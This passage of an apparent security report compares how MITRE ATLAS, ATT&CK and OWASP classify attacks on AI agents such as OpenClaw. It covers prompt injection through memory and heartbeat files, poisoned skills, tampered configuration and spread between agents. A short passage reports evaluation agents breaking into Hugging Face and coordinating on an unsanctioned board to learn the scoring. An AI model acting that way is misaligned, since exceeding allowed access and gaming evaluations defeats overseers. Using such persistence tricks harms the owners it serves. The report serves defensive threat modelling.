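| Text in a file that the agent rereads | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081), LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, AI Agent (T0108) | T1053 only on a broad reading |
| A timed job in the agent's own scheduler | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), Triggered, T0108; T0081 if a job counts as configuration | T1053 only on a broad reading |
| A job in the operating system's scheduler | T0053; T0108 if the job makes the agent fetch orders | T1053 |
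| An automation in a cloud service | T0053, Triggered; T0108 only loosely | Perhaps Event Triggered Execution (T1546) |

Different teams could judge the second row differently. A recurring job is in one sense a saved setting, but a reader would probably take "configuration" to mean permissions and system prompts. The last row is a loose match because T0108 covers agents "present on the victim's system", and a cloud service runs on the provider's.

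These combinations are all valid, but they are hard to search. An analyst who wanted every known attack on agents' schedulers would have to read the description of every case under T0081 and T0108. Until ATLAS has an ID for these attacks, a team can tag each case with the scheduler involved and the name of the file or database where the task was stored.

### Who may write the schedule

McCauley and colleagues trace the problem to OpenClaw breaking an old rule of computer security. Under this rule, often written W^X for "write xor execute", a program should not be able to change instructions while it is running them. OpenClaw's agent could edit the files that supplied its system prompt, and its skills. They recommend a barrier that the agent cannot bypass, with the owner approving any change to those files.

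For the heartbeat, this would mean the agent can read the file but only the owner can change it. The restriction would have to cover every command the agent runs as well as its file tools, because in the demonstration a script made the change. Owners would lose some convenience, since someone who tells an agent to check the inbox every morning expects it to record the task itself.

OpenClaw's confirmation step for new scheduled jobs is a reasonable compromise, because an owner who had only asked for a summary would have good reason to refuse a job that contacts an unfamiliar server. But the step covers only jobs created through the agent's scheduling tool, so a script can bypass it by writing directly to the heartbeat file.

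Another option is to tie the schedule to a conversation, as Nous Research's Hermes agent does, so that a reset removes an attacker's instructions along with the owner's. This suits temporary jobs, such as watching for a delivery, better than a job the owner wants done every morning for a year. Expiry dates would be a weaker protection at the heartbeat's default pace, because an instruction that runs every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, and an attacker needs only one run to steal a file of access keys.

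## How OpenClaw's developers applied ATLAS to their own product

OpenClaw's developers have published their own threat model, organised by ATLAS tactics. It lists 22 threats, three of them under Persistence. All three are labelled with numbers that ATLAS uses for an Initial Access technique, and none mentions memory or scheduled tasks.

The first version, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), is dated February 4, 2026, one day after HiddenLayer published its heartbeat demonstration. The developers have since revised it, but the current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, is still labelled "1.0-draft".

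### Boundaries and flows, then threats

The developers first decided what their threat model would cover: the agent, the Gateway, the messaging apps, ClawHub, MCP servers and, in part, the owner's devices. They then drew five trust boundaries.

| Trust boundary | What the software controls there |
|---|---|
| Channel access | Who may reach the Gateway, and from which device |
| Session isolation | Which conversation a message belongs to, and which tools that agent may use |
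| Tool execution | Whether a command runs in a sandbox or on the owner's computer |
| External content | How web pages and emails reach the model, wrapped in markers with a security notice |
| Supply chain | Which skills ClawHub accepts, and from whom |

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows only one trust boundary per Gateway, which separates the people the owner trusts from everyone else. This doesn't really conflict with these five boundaries, which are places where the software can inspect what comes through.

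The threat model then lists six data flows, each with a source, a destination and a protection. For example, skill code goes from ClawHub to the agent, with moderation and scanning as the protection.

Each threat has its own table listing an ATLAS number, the attack vector (the attacker's route), the affected components, the current mitigations, the residual risk (what remains after those mitigations) and recommendations. A separate risk matrix rates 13 of the 22 threats by likelihood and impact.

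Most ratings are the developers' own judgement, with no measurements behind them. An exception is direct prompt injection, which they rated Critical in February. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* now describes the residual risk as dependent on the model and cites figures that are more useful to an owner than that rating. In a 2026 test, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reports that attackers who adapt to the best defences still succeed more than 80% of the time.

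### The three persistence threats

The table summarises the entries in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*.

| Threat | ATLAS number | Current mitigations | Residual risk | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill installation | Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (T0010.001) | Minimum account age, code scanning, review by a language model, VirusTotal | High | Sandbox for skills, more community review |
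| Skill update poisoning | T0010.001 | Version fingerprints, new scan for each version | High | Signed updates, rollback, version pinning |
| Agent configuration tampering | Supply Chain Compromise: Data (T0010.002) | File permissions | Medium | Integrity checks, a log of changes |

The developers rated malicious skills Critical in February, when ClawHub automatically checked a skill's name, description and metadata but not its code. They lowered the rating to High after adding the scanners. This modest reduction is probably right, given how often scanners miss disguised skills. They also acknowledge that an installed skill still runs with all the agent's privileges, outside any sandbox. ClawHub now requires a publisher's GitHub account to be at least 14 days old, up from a week at the time of ClawHavoc, but attackers can still create accounts two weeks ahead.

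For poisoned updates, the threat model describes an attacker who takes over a popular skill by stealing its owner's account or deceiving the owner. It leaves out the publisher who planned the attack from the start, as the Postmark copycat may have done. ATLAS's rug pull entry assumes that the attacker published the component, so it doesn't cover takeovers. Version pinning helps against both kinds of attack, so the recommendations still apply. The residual risk is High because automatic updates may deliver a malicious version before the review is complete.

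The risk matrix rates poisoned updates as only a Medium risk, with low likelihood and high impact, while their entry gives a higher residual risk. These ratings are inconsistent whether the matrix describes the danger before or after mitigations, since residual risk can't exceed the original risk. Probably nobody has revised the matrix, since its 13 rows are the same as in February and still rate malicious skills Critical, for instance. A low likelihood for poisoned updates was a reasonable guess in February but looks optimistic since the skills.sh campaign in July, even though that was on another registry.

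The entry on configuration tampering hasn't changed since February either, and it is the weakest of the three. The developers rate the residual risk Medium because the attack "requires local access". Yet three days before the date on the first version, depthfirst had published its one-click attack, which changed the agent's settings from a web page. If the page's script had local access because it ran in the owner's browser, then so does any attacker who tricks the agent into running a command, and the requirement rules out very little. File permissions, the only mitigation in the entry, don't help much when the agent and the Gateway run under the owner's account.

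Configuration tampering is also one of the nine threats missing from the risk matrix. The recommended integrity check is in the lowest of the three priority groups.

### Why configuration carries the number for data

ATLAS has had an entry for modified agent configuration (T0081) since September 2025. The developers instead used T0010.002, which in the July 2026 release covers compromised datasets and the outside services that label them, but not agent configuration.

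An old copy of ATLAS might explain the choice. The nine technique numbers in OpenClaw's threat model stop at T0051, while ATLAS's entries for agents start at about T0080, so the developers may well have worked from an outdated version. However, MITRE had already added T0081 two months before OpenClaw's first release and more than four months before the first version of the threat model.

Configuration can arguably be treated as a supply-chain problem when settings or instruction files come from outside, as in the Rules File Backdoor. The July release of ATLAS names configuration files under AI Software (T0010.001) and cites the Rules File Backdoor research as its source, so the developers chose the wrong sub-technique even for that case. If an attacker edits a file already on the owner's computer, the attack doesn't involve the supply chain.

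This is most likely a mistake, especially as the same mapping contains a clearer one. Three threats about stolen data are labelled T0009, Collection, but ATLAS has no technique with that number. Collection is a tactic, TA0009, and somebody seems to have dropped the A. Both errors appear in the February version and in every revision since.

The Persistence heading is easier to defend than the numbers. ATLAS treats supply-chain compromise as a way in, but an installed skill also gives the attacker a foothold. However, the developers' example attack chains suggest that they were thinking mostly about entry. One goes from a malicious skill to evading moderation to stealing credentials, and none of the three includes a step for maintaining access.

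### Where memory and the schedule went

None of the other 19 threats covers memory or scheduled tasks. Indirect prompt injection, under Execution, covers the hostile web page that might plant a false memory, but not the memory itself. Session data extraction, under Discovery, covers an attacker who asks the agent about earlier conversations, which reads stored information without changing it. Configuration tampering could include the heartbeat file on a broad reading, but the entry lists only the agent's configuration and tool policies as affected.

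The office manager's case shows this gap. The courier website's hidden text on Monday matches the entry for indirect prompt injection, and the copied documents on Friday match the entry for unauthorised message sending, but no entry describes the note that connected the two events. A reader who used the threat model to plan a clean-up would block the website and perhaps restrict outgoing messages, but would leave the note in place.

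The list of data flows may explain the omission. It includes flows between the agent and the Gateway, the tools, the messaging apps, outside websites and ClawHub, but none between the agent and its own stored files. Anyone who looked for threats along those six flows would have had no reason to consider memory. For outside websites, the list includes only the agent's requests, not the pages that come back, although the trust boundary for external content covers those pages.

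OpenClaw's security policy may also have played a part. It treats memory files as trusted, so the developers reject vulnerability reports that depend on write access to memory or other workspace files, including the heartbeat file. This saves them from investigating complaints that owners can edit their own files, but it works less well for identifying threats because the agent can edit those files too.

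The policy doesn't fully explain the gap either. The developers apply the same rule to the agent's configuration, yet the threat model has an entry for configuration tampering. The February version also stated that nothing was explicitly out of scope. The developers have since added origin labels to OpenClaw's memory, so they clearly take the threat seriously, but they haven't updated the threat model to match.

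The developers may have another list of threats besides the one in the documentation. According to ai-hpc's *Lecture 41*, part of a course on AI agents, OpenClaw's separate trust site has a draft with 37 threats, six of them critical. This longer draft may well cover memory or scheduling, but an owner who relies on the main documentation would have to learn about both elsewhere.

### Where MITRE's table differs

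According to the edit history of OpenClaw's *Threat Model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), the developers added their text to the project on February 8, 2026. MITRE published its own analysis of OpenClaw the next day, so the two teams probably didn't work from each other's finished versions.

OpenClaw's developers started from a diagram of their software, whereas MITRE started from incidents (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*).

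| Subject | OpenClaw's threat model | MITRE's February table |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Persistence: AI Software | Initial Access: AI Software |
| Poisoned skill updates | Persistence: AI Software | No row of their own |
| Changed configuration | Persistence: Data | Defense Evasion: Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Poisoned memory | No entry | Persistence: AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Stolen keys and tokens | Initial Access, and Collection and Exfiltration | Credential Access |
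| Commands run on the owner's computer | Impact: Erode AI Model Integrity | Privilege Escalation: Escape to Host |
| A compromised language model | No entry | Initial Access: Supply Chain Compromise, Model |
| Scheduled tasks | No entry | No row of their own |

The teams agree that malicious skills are compromised AI software, and that direct and indirect prompt injection belong under Execution. They also agree that a changed configuration is a threat, but each chose one of the two tactics ATLAS gives for it. OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* covers only attempts to get text past ClawHub's moderation or past the markers around outside content. It doesn't cover an attacker who switches a safeguard off.

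They differ more on how much configuration matters. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists modified configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations, alongside prompt injection and the misuse of tools. OpenClaw's developers rated its residual risk Medium and left it out of the matrix. Two of the four incidents involved modified configuration, though the sample is small and MITRE chose the incidents because they were notable.

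Some of the other differences arise because OpenClaw's threat model uses only nine of ATLAS's 16 tactics. It leaves out Credential Access, Privilege Escalation and Command and Control, among others, so threats that belong under those tactics had to be placed under different ones. This is presumably why it classifies running commands on the owner's computer under a technique for eroding a model's integrity, even though the attack does nothing to the language model.

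Several descriptions of OpenClaw's weaknesses in MITRE's table, including the one about undifferentiated memory, match a risk list from Palo Alto Networks word for word. It isn't clear which came first, but where the two agree, they should count as one opinion rather than two independent ones.

### Using a catalogue as a checklist

*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends ATLAS because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". OpenClaw's developers had the vocabulary and still overlooked memory, probably because of how they used it. They seem to have taken the headings from ATLAS, filled them with threats they already had in mind and then looked for numbers to attach. Developers who work in that order use the catalogue only to label threats, so it can't help them find any they have forgotten.

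A team can also work in the other order, going through every technique that ATLAS lists under Persistence and asking whether an attacker could use it against the product. In February, this would have turned up context poisoning and modified configuration almost immediately, but not the heartbeat, because ATLAS had no technique for an agent's scheduler. A better list of data flows, one that included every file the agent both writes and rereads, could have turned up the heartbeat. A team needs both methods, and neither takes long for a single product.

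Developers who know the product can also identify threats that a general catalogue tends to miss. OpenClaw's developers listed poisoned updates five months before the skills.sh campaign, while MITRE's table had no row for them. They also listed stolen pairing codes, which connect a new device or contact to the Gateway, and floods of messages that run up the owner's bill for AI services. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) similarly sorted 190 security advisories about OpenClaw by the part of the software affected and the kind of trust that failed. This sorting helps a developer decide what to repair, but it is less useful for comparing OpenClaw with another agent.

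Developers who use a checklist should also record the items they rule out. A reader of OpenClaw's threat model can't tell whether the developers considered the agent's memory and dismissed it or never considered it. If they had written that memory was out of scope and why, an outsider could have objected that web pages can write to memory too.

The threat model should state which release of ATLAS the developers used. They updated their mitigations and several residual-risk ratings during 2026, but kept the same ATLAS technique numbers as the catalogue grew. On March 30, ATLAS added AI Agent Tool (T0010.005), which fits a malicious skill better than AI Software does.

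A wrong ATLAS number does little harm to someone who reads the whole entry, because the integrity checks and log of changes listed there are the right response to a tampered configuration whatever its number. But it misleads people who search or count by number. A company that searched OpenClaw's threat model for T0080 or T0081 would find nothing and could reasonably conclude that the product had no such problem.

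The persistence page would need only a few corrections to match the July release of ATLAS. Malicious skills and poisoned updates would move to T0010.005, with the rug pull entry (T0109) added where the publisher is the attacker. Configuration tampering would become T0081. The page would also need new entries for poisoned memory, under T0080.000, and for recurring tasks, for which the closest available techniques are T0081 and triggered prompt injection.

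## Which attack surfaces the frameworks leave uncovered

None of the three main frameworks has a good entry for every part of an agent that attackers changed in these cases. ATLAS comes closest, but as of July 2026 it seems to have had nothing specific to an agent's own schedule. The table compares that July release with version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, and OWASP's agentic list, from December 2025. The marks have these meanings:

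- "Own entry" means that the framework has an entry whose definition covers this surface, and a defender could learn from it how the attack works there.
- "Partial" means that an analyst could record the attack under an existing entry, but the entry leaves out where the attacker's change is stored or what makes it take effect.
- "None" means that no entry covers the part of the attack that lasts, even if one covers an earlier step.

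| Attack surface | ATLAS | ATT&CK | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Own entry (T0080.000) | Partial (T1565.001) | Own entry (ASI06) |
| Skills in a public registry | Own entry (T0115.002) | Partial (T1195, T1176) | Own entry (ASI04) |
| Updates to an approved component | Own entry (T0109) | Partial (T1195) | Own entry (ASI04) |
| A web page that a skill relies on | Partial (T0051.001) | Partial (T1698) | Own entry (ASI04) |
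| The check that a plugin is the approved version | Partial (T0010, T0109) | Partial (T1553) | Partial (ASI04) |
| Security settings | Own entry (T0081) | Partial (T1685) | Partial (ASI03) |
| Instruction files | Own entry (T0081) | Partial (T1565.001) | Partial (ASI06) |
| The agent's own schedule | Partial (T0081, T0094) | Partial (T1053) | None |

ATT&CK gets "partial" in every row because agents run on ordinary computers, so some general entry nearly always applies. Rees lists two new entries for prompt injection in version 20, Indirect (T1698) and Direct (T1699), but both are under Execution. None of the 22 techniques under Persistence is specific to agents. The nearest match is Software Extensions (T1176), which almost covers malicious skills, but a defender who followed that entry would have no reason to look in a skills folder.

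Rating OWASP "own entry" on all three surfaces is generous, because a single category, ASI04, covers them all. A team that recorded all three attacks under ASI04 couldn't tell from its records which defence had failed.

The ATLAS mark for public registries needs a qualification because MITRE rewrote its tool poisoning entry (T0110) on July 31 and suggested that a package which only delivers ordinary malware may belong elsewhere. Most of the ClawHavoc skills fit that description. However, the entry for publishing poisoned tools (T0115.002) cites a report by OpenSourceMalware on malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry. An analyst can use T0115.002 for the upload and the general supply-chain entry (T0010) for what followed.

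Several techniques in the July release come close to covering the web page behind AIR's skill. Runtime Response (T0110.002), a new sub-technique, covers a malicious tool that returns instructions to the agent. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) covers false content in a source that the agent's tools consult, and refers analysts to Drive-by Compromise (T0078) when the content comes from the attacker's own website. Neither T0110.002 nor T0099 describes an outside page that a skill presents as trustworthy and that later changes.

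The schedule row is the most open to dispute. ATLAS has an entry for instructions that wait for a future event, such as a keyword or the user's next message (Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, T0094). This covers the delay, but MITRE describes it as a way to avoid detection or get round controls, and doesn't mention a task that repeats every half hour. OWASP's Tool Misuse (ASI02) could cover a hijacked agent creating a scheduled job, but not the job itself. If OpenClaw's heartbeat file counts as stored context, it could go under ASI06 and "none" would become "partial", but this would still leave out jobs in the agent's database.

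OWASP's mark for security settings is also debatable. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers an attacker using a stolen token, as in the one-click attack on OpenClaw, but it doesn't cover the approval prompt staying off after the owner replaces the token.

### One approval, lasting permission

All these surfaces come from known attacks, so the table can't reveal one that nobody has attacked yet. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, took a different approach. They followed a skill through its creation, distribution, deployment and execution, and asked at each point what an attacker could do. The result is a list of 19 attack scenarios in seven categories:

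| Where the attack is | Categories |
|---|---|
| Reaching the user and gaining trust | Supply-chain compromise, consent abuse |
| Acting through the skill | Prompt injection, code execution, data theft |
| Going beyond the session or the agent | Persistence, spread between agents |

Li and colleagues also matched seven documented incidents to the 19 scenarios. Because there were so few incidents, they labelled each scenario with the strength of its public evidence, much as MITRE labels maturity in ATLAS. They also recorded how feasible a remedy would be, which ATLAS's maturity label doesn't cover.

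Most of the seven categories have a counterpart in ATLAS, but consent abuse is only partly covered. A user who approves a skill once may give it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used this to run live ransomware through a skill. The nearest ATLAS entry in the case tables, Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0011.002), covers the victim's use of a malicious tool, but not a permission that remains in force after the user has forgotten giving it.

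This matters for clean-up as well as prevention. After the skills.sh campaign, an owner who removed the malicious skills would also have needed to check what they had allowed those skills to do. If the agent stores approvals separately from skills, deleting a skill's folder might leave its approval in place. A defender who worked only from the ATLAS entries for that campaign could easily miss the leftover approval.

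Some risks come from the skill format, and others depend on the product that runs the skill. The same skill runs in a sandbox through the Claude API but can have the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which now also offers isolation modes. The format doesn't require a skill to declare what access it needs, so neither the owner nor an auditing tool can judge whether a sandbox is strict enough. A catalogue entry can't determine this for every product, so each team has to assess its own.

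ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, show that these risks weren't inevitable. Plugins ran on the provider's servers, could do only what a published specification listed, and went through review before release. But they were harder to write than skills and couldn't describe long procedures, and few people adopted them. Skills don't have these drawbacks, but they also lack most of these protections.

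Li and colleagues conclude that small fixes alone can't solve three basic problems: skills mix instructions with data, one approval lasts indefinitely, and nothing enforces a skill's stated permissions. This seems too pessimistic about approvals. Cursor dealt with MCPoison by asking for approval again whenever a tool's entry changed, and a product that runs skills could do the same without changing the skill format. Separating instructions from data is much harder, since a skill consists largely of instructions.

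### What 65.3% coverage means

Other gaps appear only when several agents work together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to such systems. OWASP's agentic project had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the CDAO, the US Defense Department's office for data and AI, scored highest on the development and operation of agents.

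Nguyen and colleagues compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then had a generative AI model propose threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A certified specialist in agent systems did the first review, and the final list had 193 main items in nine categories, including memory poisoning, identity, and the link between agents and tools. Nguyen and colleagues then scored each framework on each item using a three-point scale.

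OWASP's overall coverage figure of 65.3% is easy to misread because scores probably run from 1 to 3, as the published averages suggest. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still score 1 on every item, or 33.3% of the maximum. OWASP's 65.3% would be an average of about 1.96, just below the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum acceptable average. Measured from no coverage to full coverage, its result would be about 48%. This probably explains why the paper also reports that no framework reached majority coverage of any category.

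The weakest category across all 16 frameworks was non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231. A non-deterministic agent may act differently when given the same input twice, so it may pass a test today and fail it tomorrow. Because this is a testing problem rather than something an attacker does, a catalogue of attacker behaviour would understandably score badly on it. Data leakage, the next weakest at 1.340, is more worrying because it is a common goal of attackers.

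The method also tends to produce low scores. The researchers told the model to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, partly to avoid repeating published guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, so any framework that concentrates on familiar threats was likely to look incomplete. The instruction is reasonable for finding new threats, but it makes the study weak evidence of how well a framework covers an agent's risks as a whole. One reviewer would also struggle to check 1,700 proposals closely.

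Some of the individual threats are useful regardless of the scores. In one, an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday to a system that approves requests automatically after two hours, so the request goes through before anyone returns on Monday. In another, a person approves "Schedule follow-up emails" without seeing that the task uses five tools, including one that searches a database of 50,000 customer records. When several agents share a job, each may show only its own tools, so nobody sees the whole sequence. In either case, a human approval safeguard can fail without anyone changing its settings.

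### Gaps that had already closed

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association behind MAESTRO, alleged several gaps in ATLAS in a March 2026 draft. One claim, that ATLAS excludes command and control, was wrong because MITRE created that tactic in April 2024 and still listed it in May and July 2026.

The draft used the counts from the September 2025 release of ATLAS, which had 15 tactics. MITRE has added only one tactic since then, Lateral Movement, so Command and Control must have been among the 15. An old copy of ATLAS therefore doesn't explain the error.

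A narrower complaint would have been fair in September 2025, when ATLAS covered less about attackers who relay commands through AI services or agents. MITRE added AI Service API (T0096), for commands hidden in an AI service's normal traffic, in December 2025 and AI Agent (T0108) in January 2026. In June it added an entry for relaying commands through an AI service's website (T0114). The first two were already in the catalogue when the draft appeared.

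MITRE added separate ATLAS entries for two supply-chain attacks, rug pulls (T0109) and poisoned agent tools (T0110), on March 30, 2026. Criticism from earlier that month that ATLAS lacked such entries was correct at the time but is now out of date. The July release labels both attacks "realized".

The draft also proposed the numbers T0090 to T0095 for new techniques, but MITRE had assigned all six to other techniques by early November 2025. T0090, for example, is OS Credential Dumping, which covers stealing passwords and keys from the operating system. A company that adopted the draft's numbers would record incidents under labels that mean something else in ATLAS.

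The draft is on firmer ground about attacks that spread between agents and about credentials that one agent passes to another.

### From one agent to the next

Suppose the poisoned note in the office manager's memory file had also told her agent to repeat the instruction in every message to another agent. On Friday, her agent sends the week's shipping costs to the accountant's agent, which saves the instruction as advice from a trusted colleague. If the manager then removed every trace from her own computer, the accountant's agent would still have a copy and might send it back the following week.

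ATLAS covers parts of this. Its Lateral Movement tactic, which MITRE created in October 2025, describes attackers moving through a victim's AI systems and lists agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. Earlier releases also had an entry for prompts that make a model copy them into its output (T0061). The entry for Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) notes that a malicious prompt can stay in a company's systems for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.

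These entries don't quite describe what went wrong with the accountant's agent. It received an expected message from an agent it was supposed to trust. The attacker didn't need a stolen password or a second web page. To contain the attack, an investigator has to find every agent that received a message from the first one, and then those agents' contacts too. The frameworks could cover this in a separate entry, with a recommendation that defenders keep records of messages between agents.

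OWASP covers this better, with separate categories for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) and Cascading Failures (ASI08), in which a fault in one agent spreads to others. ATT&CK has long had an entry for Internal Spearphishing (T1534), where an attacker uses one employee's account to deceive another. This is a good comparison for attacks between agents, although the technique assumes the target is a person.

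There is still little evidence on multi-agent attacks, which may partly explain the gap in ATLAS. Truong-Le and colleagues make these attacks one of eight classes in their review, but only four of their 98 sources were mainly about them. Li and colleagues also give them their own category, so researchers seem to agree that the threat is distinct.

When one agent delegates a task to another, an attacker who controls the first agent's instructions can also use the second agent's authority without stealing any credentials. For example, an agent that books travel may need access to its owner's calendar and company card. If it hands the booking to a second agent, it may pass on that access, or the second agent may use broader permissions of its own.

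ATLAS has entries for passwords and keys that attackers take from an agent's configuration (T0083) or find through its tools (T0098), and for access tokens that attackers use to impersonate someone (T0091.000). The usual response to theft is to replace the stolen credential, but that wouldn't help the owner of the travel agent for long, because the first agent would pass on the new token with its next request. A better defence is to give the second agent a token that works only for this booking and expires soon afterwards.

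OWASP's ASI03 is the closest match because it includes abuse of delegated authority. In ATLAS, a sub-technique might be enough. It would need to describe an agent that uses valid permissions on behalf of someone who shouldn't have them, so that investigators don't look for a theft.

### Techniques without defences

MITRE's D3FEND catalogue should help defenders decide how to respond to a technique they find in ATLAS, but in August 2026 it had yet to link some techniques, including modified configuration (T0081), to defences. Late that month, according to MITRE, it also had no artifacts, its term for the objects that an attack affects, for AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) or *Local AI Agent* (T0112.000). The latter covers attackers who take over a whole computer through an agent running on it.

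For tool poisoning, the objects would include the tool's description, its code and the results it returns. For modified configuration, they would include the settings file and the list of tools. D3FEND already covers files and programs in general, so much of the work would be connecting existing defences to these new objects. MITRE invites outsiders to contribute the missing connections.

D3FEND was also slow to pick up changes in ATLAS. Until July 31, the ATLAS definition of tool poisoning covered only harmless tools that an attacker later compromised. MITRE then expanded it to include tools poisoned before their first release. D3FEND still showed the old definition on August 24, so for more than three weeks the two catalogues had different definitions under the same number.

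ATLAS has its own list of defensive measures, such as code signing. MITRE counted 26 of them in the September 2025 release. Defenders can still use this list, but the missing links in D3FEND make it harder to get from a particular attack to a particular control. ATT&CK users are much better served. According to MITRE, version 20's Enterprise matrix comes with 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which are more specific instructions for spotting an attack in a system's records.

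Filling in D3FEND would solve only part of the problem, because most of the defences listed for agents would be reasonable but untested suggestions. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source recommended a safeguard against a particular attack. The safeguard had been tested against that attack in only 278 of those cases (42%), and strong results were uncommon.

A long list of detection rules can make coverage look better than it is. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) studied 144 rules that use Windows security logs, and its *Blog Posts* reports that a list of the ATT&CK techniques the rules cover doesn't show how deep or reliable the detection is. A company with a rule for new Windows scheduled tasks could mark T1053 as covered and still miss a changed heartbeat file.

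### When there is no attacker

ATLAS and ATT&CK describe what adversaries do, and most ATLAS definitions begin with "Adversaries may". They can therefore miss harm that an agent causes without an attacker. For example, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) covers an attacker who uses an agent to delete files. It doesn't apply if the agent deletes the same files because it misunderstood its owner, even though the damage is identical.

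OWASP has a category for this, Rogue Agents (ASI10), which covers agents that depart from their intended purpose or act outside their authority. It focuses on the agent's behaviour after the problem starts, even if an attack may have started it. It can also include an agent that nobody attacked, which makes it useful for incidents that don't fit anywhere in ATLAS.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An analyst could record many of the individual steps in ATT&CK, since a break-in looks much the same whoever carries it out. The message board is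 harder to classify because it let the agents share information and coordinate, as a command-and-control channel does, but no outside attacker was giving the orders.

A threat modeller can get round this by treating the agent itself as a possible adversary. The tactics then become questions about what the agent could do, such as whether it could reach passwords, switch off its own monitoring or save instructions that a later session would follow. This works well for persistence, because an agent that writes to its own memory, settings and schedule can leave something behind in the same places as an outside attacker. Initial Access fits less well, since the owner has already given the agent access.

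Autonomy causes a similar difficulty when a human attacker is involved. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. They matched all 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK version 18. The highest-risk attacker used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. The highest-risk attacker differed in using an AI agent that chained the steps together and made decisions during the operation, and ATT&CK had no technique ID for that.

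Guru and colleagues want new categories that cut across the existing techniques, and were discussing this with MITRE in June 2026. Autonomy might be better recorded as a label on the whole incident than as another technique, because a technique describes an action, not whether a person or an agent chose it. ATLAS comes closest with Deploy AI Agent (T0103), which covers attackers who launch their own agents in a victim's systems. MITRE notes there that an agent's freedom to decide also means a loss of control for the attacker.

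### Whether to add more entries

MITRE has good reasons to leave some gaps open. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so the catalogue will always lag behind the newest attacks. That standard also keeps readers from spending money on defences against imaginary attacks, which can accumulate quickly, as a list of 1,700 threats from an AI model shows. The Enterprise matrix grew by only five techniques between versions 19 and 20, from the 222 that MITRE listed in April to 227.

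This argument is weaker for ATLAS, which accepts research and demonstrations as evidence. Its July release includes Runtime Response, which is labelled only "feasible". HiddenLayer's heartbeat attack has been an ATLAS case study since early 2026, and a technique based on it would qualify as "demonstrated". So a lack of evidence doesn't explain why ATLAS had no entry for an agent's schedule in July.

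The other objection is that too many narrow entries make a catalogue hard to use. Each addition gives analysts another option to consider and another chance to disagree. Changes also create work for people who already use the old version. Tidal Cyber (2026) complained that splitting Defense Evasion in ATT&CK forced security teams to update their detection strategies and procedures, although the company was announcing a product to help with that work.

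MITRE tags ATLAS techniques with the kind of system they affect, such as predictive AI, generative AI or agentic AI, but the tags aren't yet reliable enough to use alone. Someone who filtered for agentic AI would miss two techniques that are relevant to agents. Escape to Host (T0105) has only the tag for ordinary company systems, even though MITRE uses it for a step in the one-click attack on OpenClaw. The entry for stolen browser sessions (T0091.001) has only the predictive AI tag, although its definition mentions agents' control panels.

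A narrow entry is worth having when it changes what a defender does, as MITRE's July split of tool poisoning does. To find a poisoned description, a reviewer has to read everything the model receives about the tool, some of which the user's screen may not show. To find hidden behaviour in the code, such as the extra recipient in the Postmark copycat, the reviewer has to check the code or what the tool sends out. Poisoned answers may appear only while the tool is running. Anyone who doesn't need this detail can still use the parent entry, T0110.

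Truong-Le and colleagues used a stricter rule to keep their own list manageable. They counted attacks separately if the attacker needed different access, the malicious content entered or took effect in a different way, or the underlying mechanism was different. They grouped together attacks that differed only in wording, target model, goal or damage.

By that rule, an agent's schedule deserves its own ATLAS entry, because a timer triggers the attack without any user action. Spread between agents probably does too, since the malicious text travels through messages the agents are meant to exchange. Passed-on credentials could be a sub-technique under the existing entry for using other people's tokens. AIR's linked page is a weaker candidate, because the agent still follows hostile text it has read from a website, and broadening the rug pull entry would cover it.
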